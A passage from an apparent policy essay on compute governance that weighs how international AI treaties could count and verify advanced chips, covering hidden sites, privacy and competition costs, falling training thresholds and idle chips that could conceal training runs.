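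Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips by combining compulsory declarations with sales records, electricity data, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would need to do this search only once if a register captured every new chip. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first part of a treaty to fail as the limit on training falls. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

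*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more hopeful. It argues that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two conclusions are compatible, because it is much easier to monitor a data centre that inspectors know about than to prove that no others exist.

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check that could back each other up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. The checks based on people could start soonest and can also uncover secret sites, but they depend on somebody talking. Existing chips may not be secure enough for the checks that rely on their security features, and replacing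 four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

### The case against counting

Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. A government with a list of who owns which chips knows whom to inspect, but also whom to pressure. Searching electricity records is even more intrusive. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's public utility gave them lists of customers whose average use exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. A site with 16 H100s uses about seven times that much power.

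Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls. A government can follow this advice for most of the five decisions, but it is much harder to follow under a strict treaty, because a lower limit on training requires inspectors to examine smaller sites.

Counting rules can also favour large companies. If registration and audits cost $100,000 a year, a firm with 200 chips pays $500 per chip and one with a million chips pays 10 cents. Exempting small owners helps only if the limit is high enough. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a start-up with three servers of eight H100s each would exceed the limit and have to move the servers to a monitored site. But large companies already know much more about the stock of chips than governments or small firms do, and published totals would reduce that advantage.

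ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a US government mandate to track chips would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. ITI represents technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding the mandate. But if buyers did switch to makers the mandate doesn't cover, a register of American chips would cover less of the world's stock.

Counts also go out of date quickly. At the world's growth rate, a perfect count would be 10 per cent too low after about six weeks, the same error as in the example of the 100,000 missing chips. A register avoids this problem if makers and owners keep it up to date.

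More efficient training is a deeper problem. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days today will take about 10,700 in one year and 3,600 in two. A cluster of 10,700 is close to the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, and one of 3,600 is well below it. A regulator could lower its threshold each year to keep up, but would then have to find ever smaller clusters. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on unregistered hardware.

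*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's view as the strongest sceptical position. Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing", and on this view governing it would require total control over computers in general, which is unrealistic at best. This is a strong argument against trying to control all AI through chips permanently, but a weaker one against monitoring the largest clusters for the next few years. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest capabilities early, so that others have time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

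### Idle chips as a reserve

An owner can put idle chips to work faster than anyone can build new ones, because the supply of advanced chips is hard to expand. The time this takes depends on the stage at which the chips became idle. Alibaba returns a standby GPU to use within seconds, while chips in storage can start running within weeks if a building with power is ready.

Using idle chips more can be cheaper for a ministry than buying new ones. Suppose its researchers have 2,000 chips that are in use half the time. Raising that to 75 per cent gives them as much extra computing as adding 1,000 chips that are also used half the time. The ministry therefore needs to know how much its existing chips are used before it decides how many to buy.

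A treaty has to count idle chips in full, because their owner could start them after the inspectors leave. In 90 days, the 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the highest limit in any of the proposed treaties. At Parshall's figure of one kilowatt per chip, they would need around 600 megawatts, not counting cooling, so satellites would probably reveal an attempt to run them all in one place.

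Inspectors can easily verify that chips are idle if the owner declares them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that chips can't run without racks, cooling and a network, so an inspector who sees them stacked on a table knows they aren't in use. Undeclared idle chips are among the hardest to find because they use no electricity and give off no heat. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records or informants.

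Working chips also have idle time, which an owner could use to hide a training run. Suppose a country has declared all of its million H100-equivalents, but inspectors can measure the work they do only to within 10 per cent of their capacity. The owners could then hide as much work as 100,000 chips can do, which again comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal such a run, because every chip would be where its owner had said it was. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would compare the jobs that owners declare with sensor-based estimates of the work the chips did. That requires a good estimate of how busy chips normally are in each kind of job, and the published measurements vary enormously.
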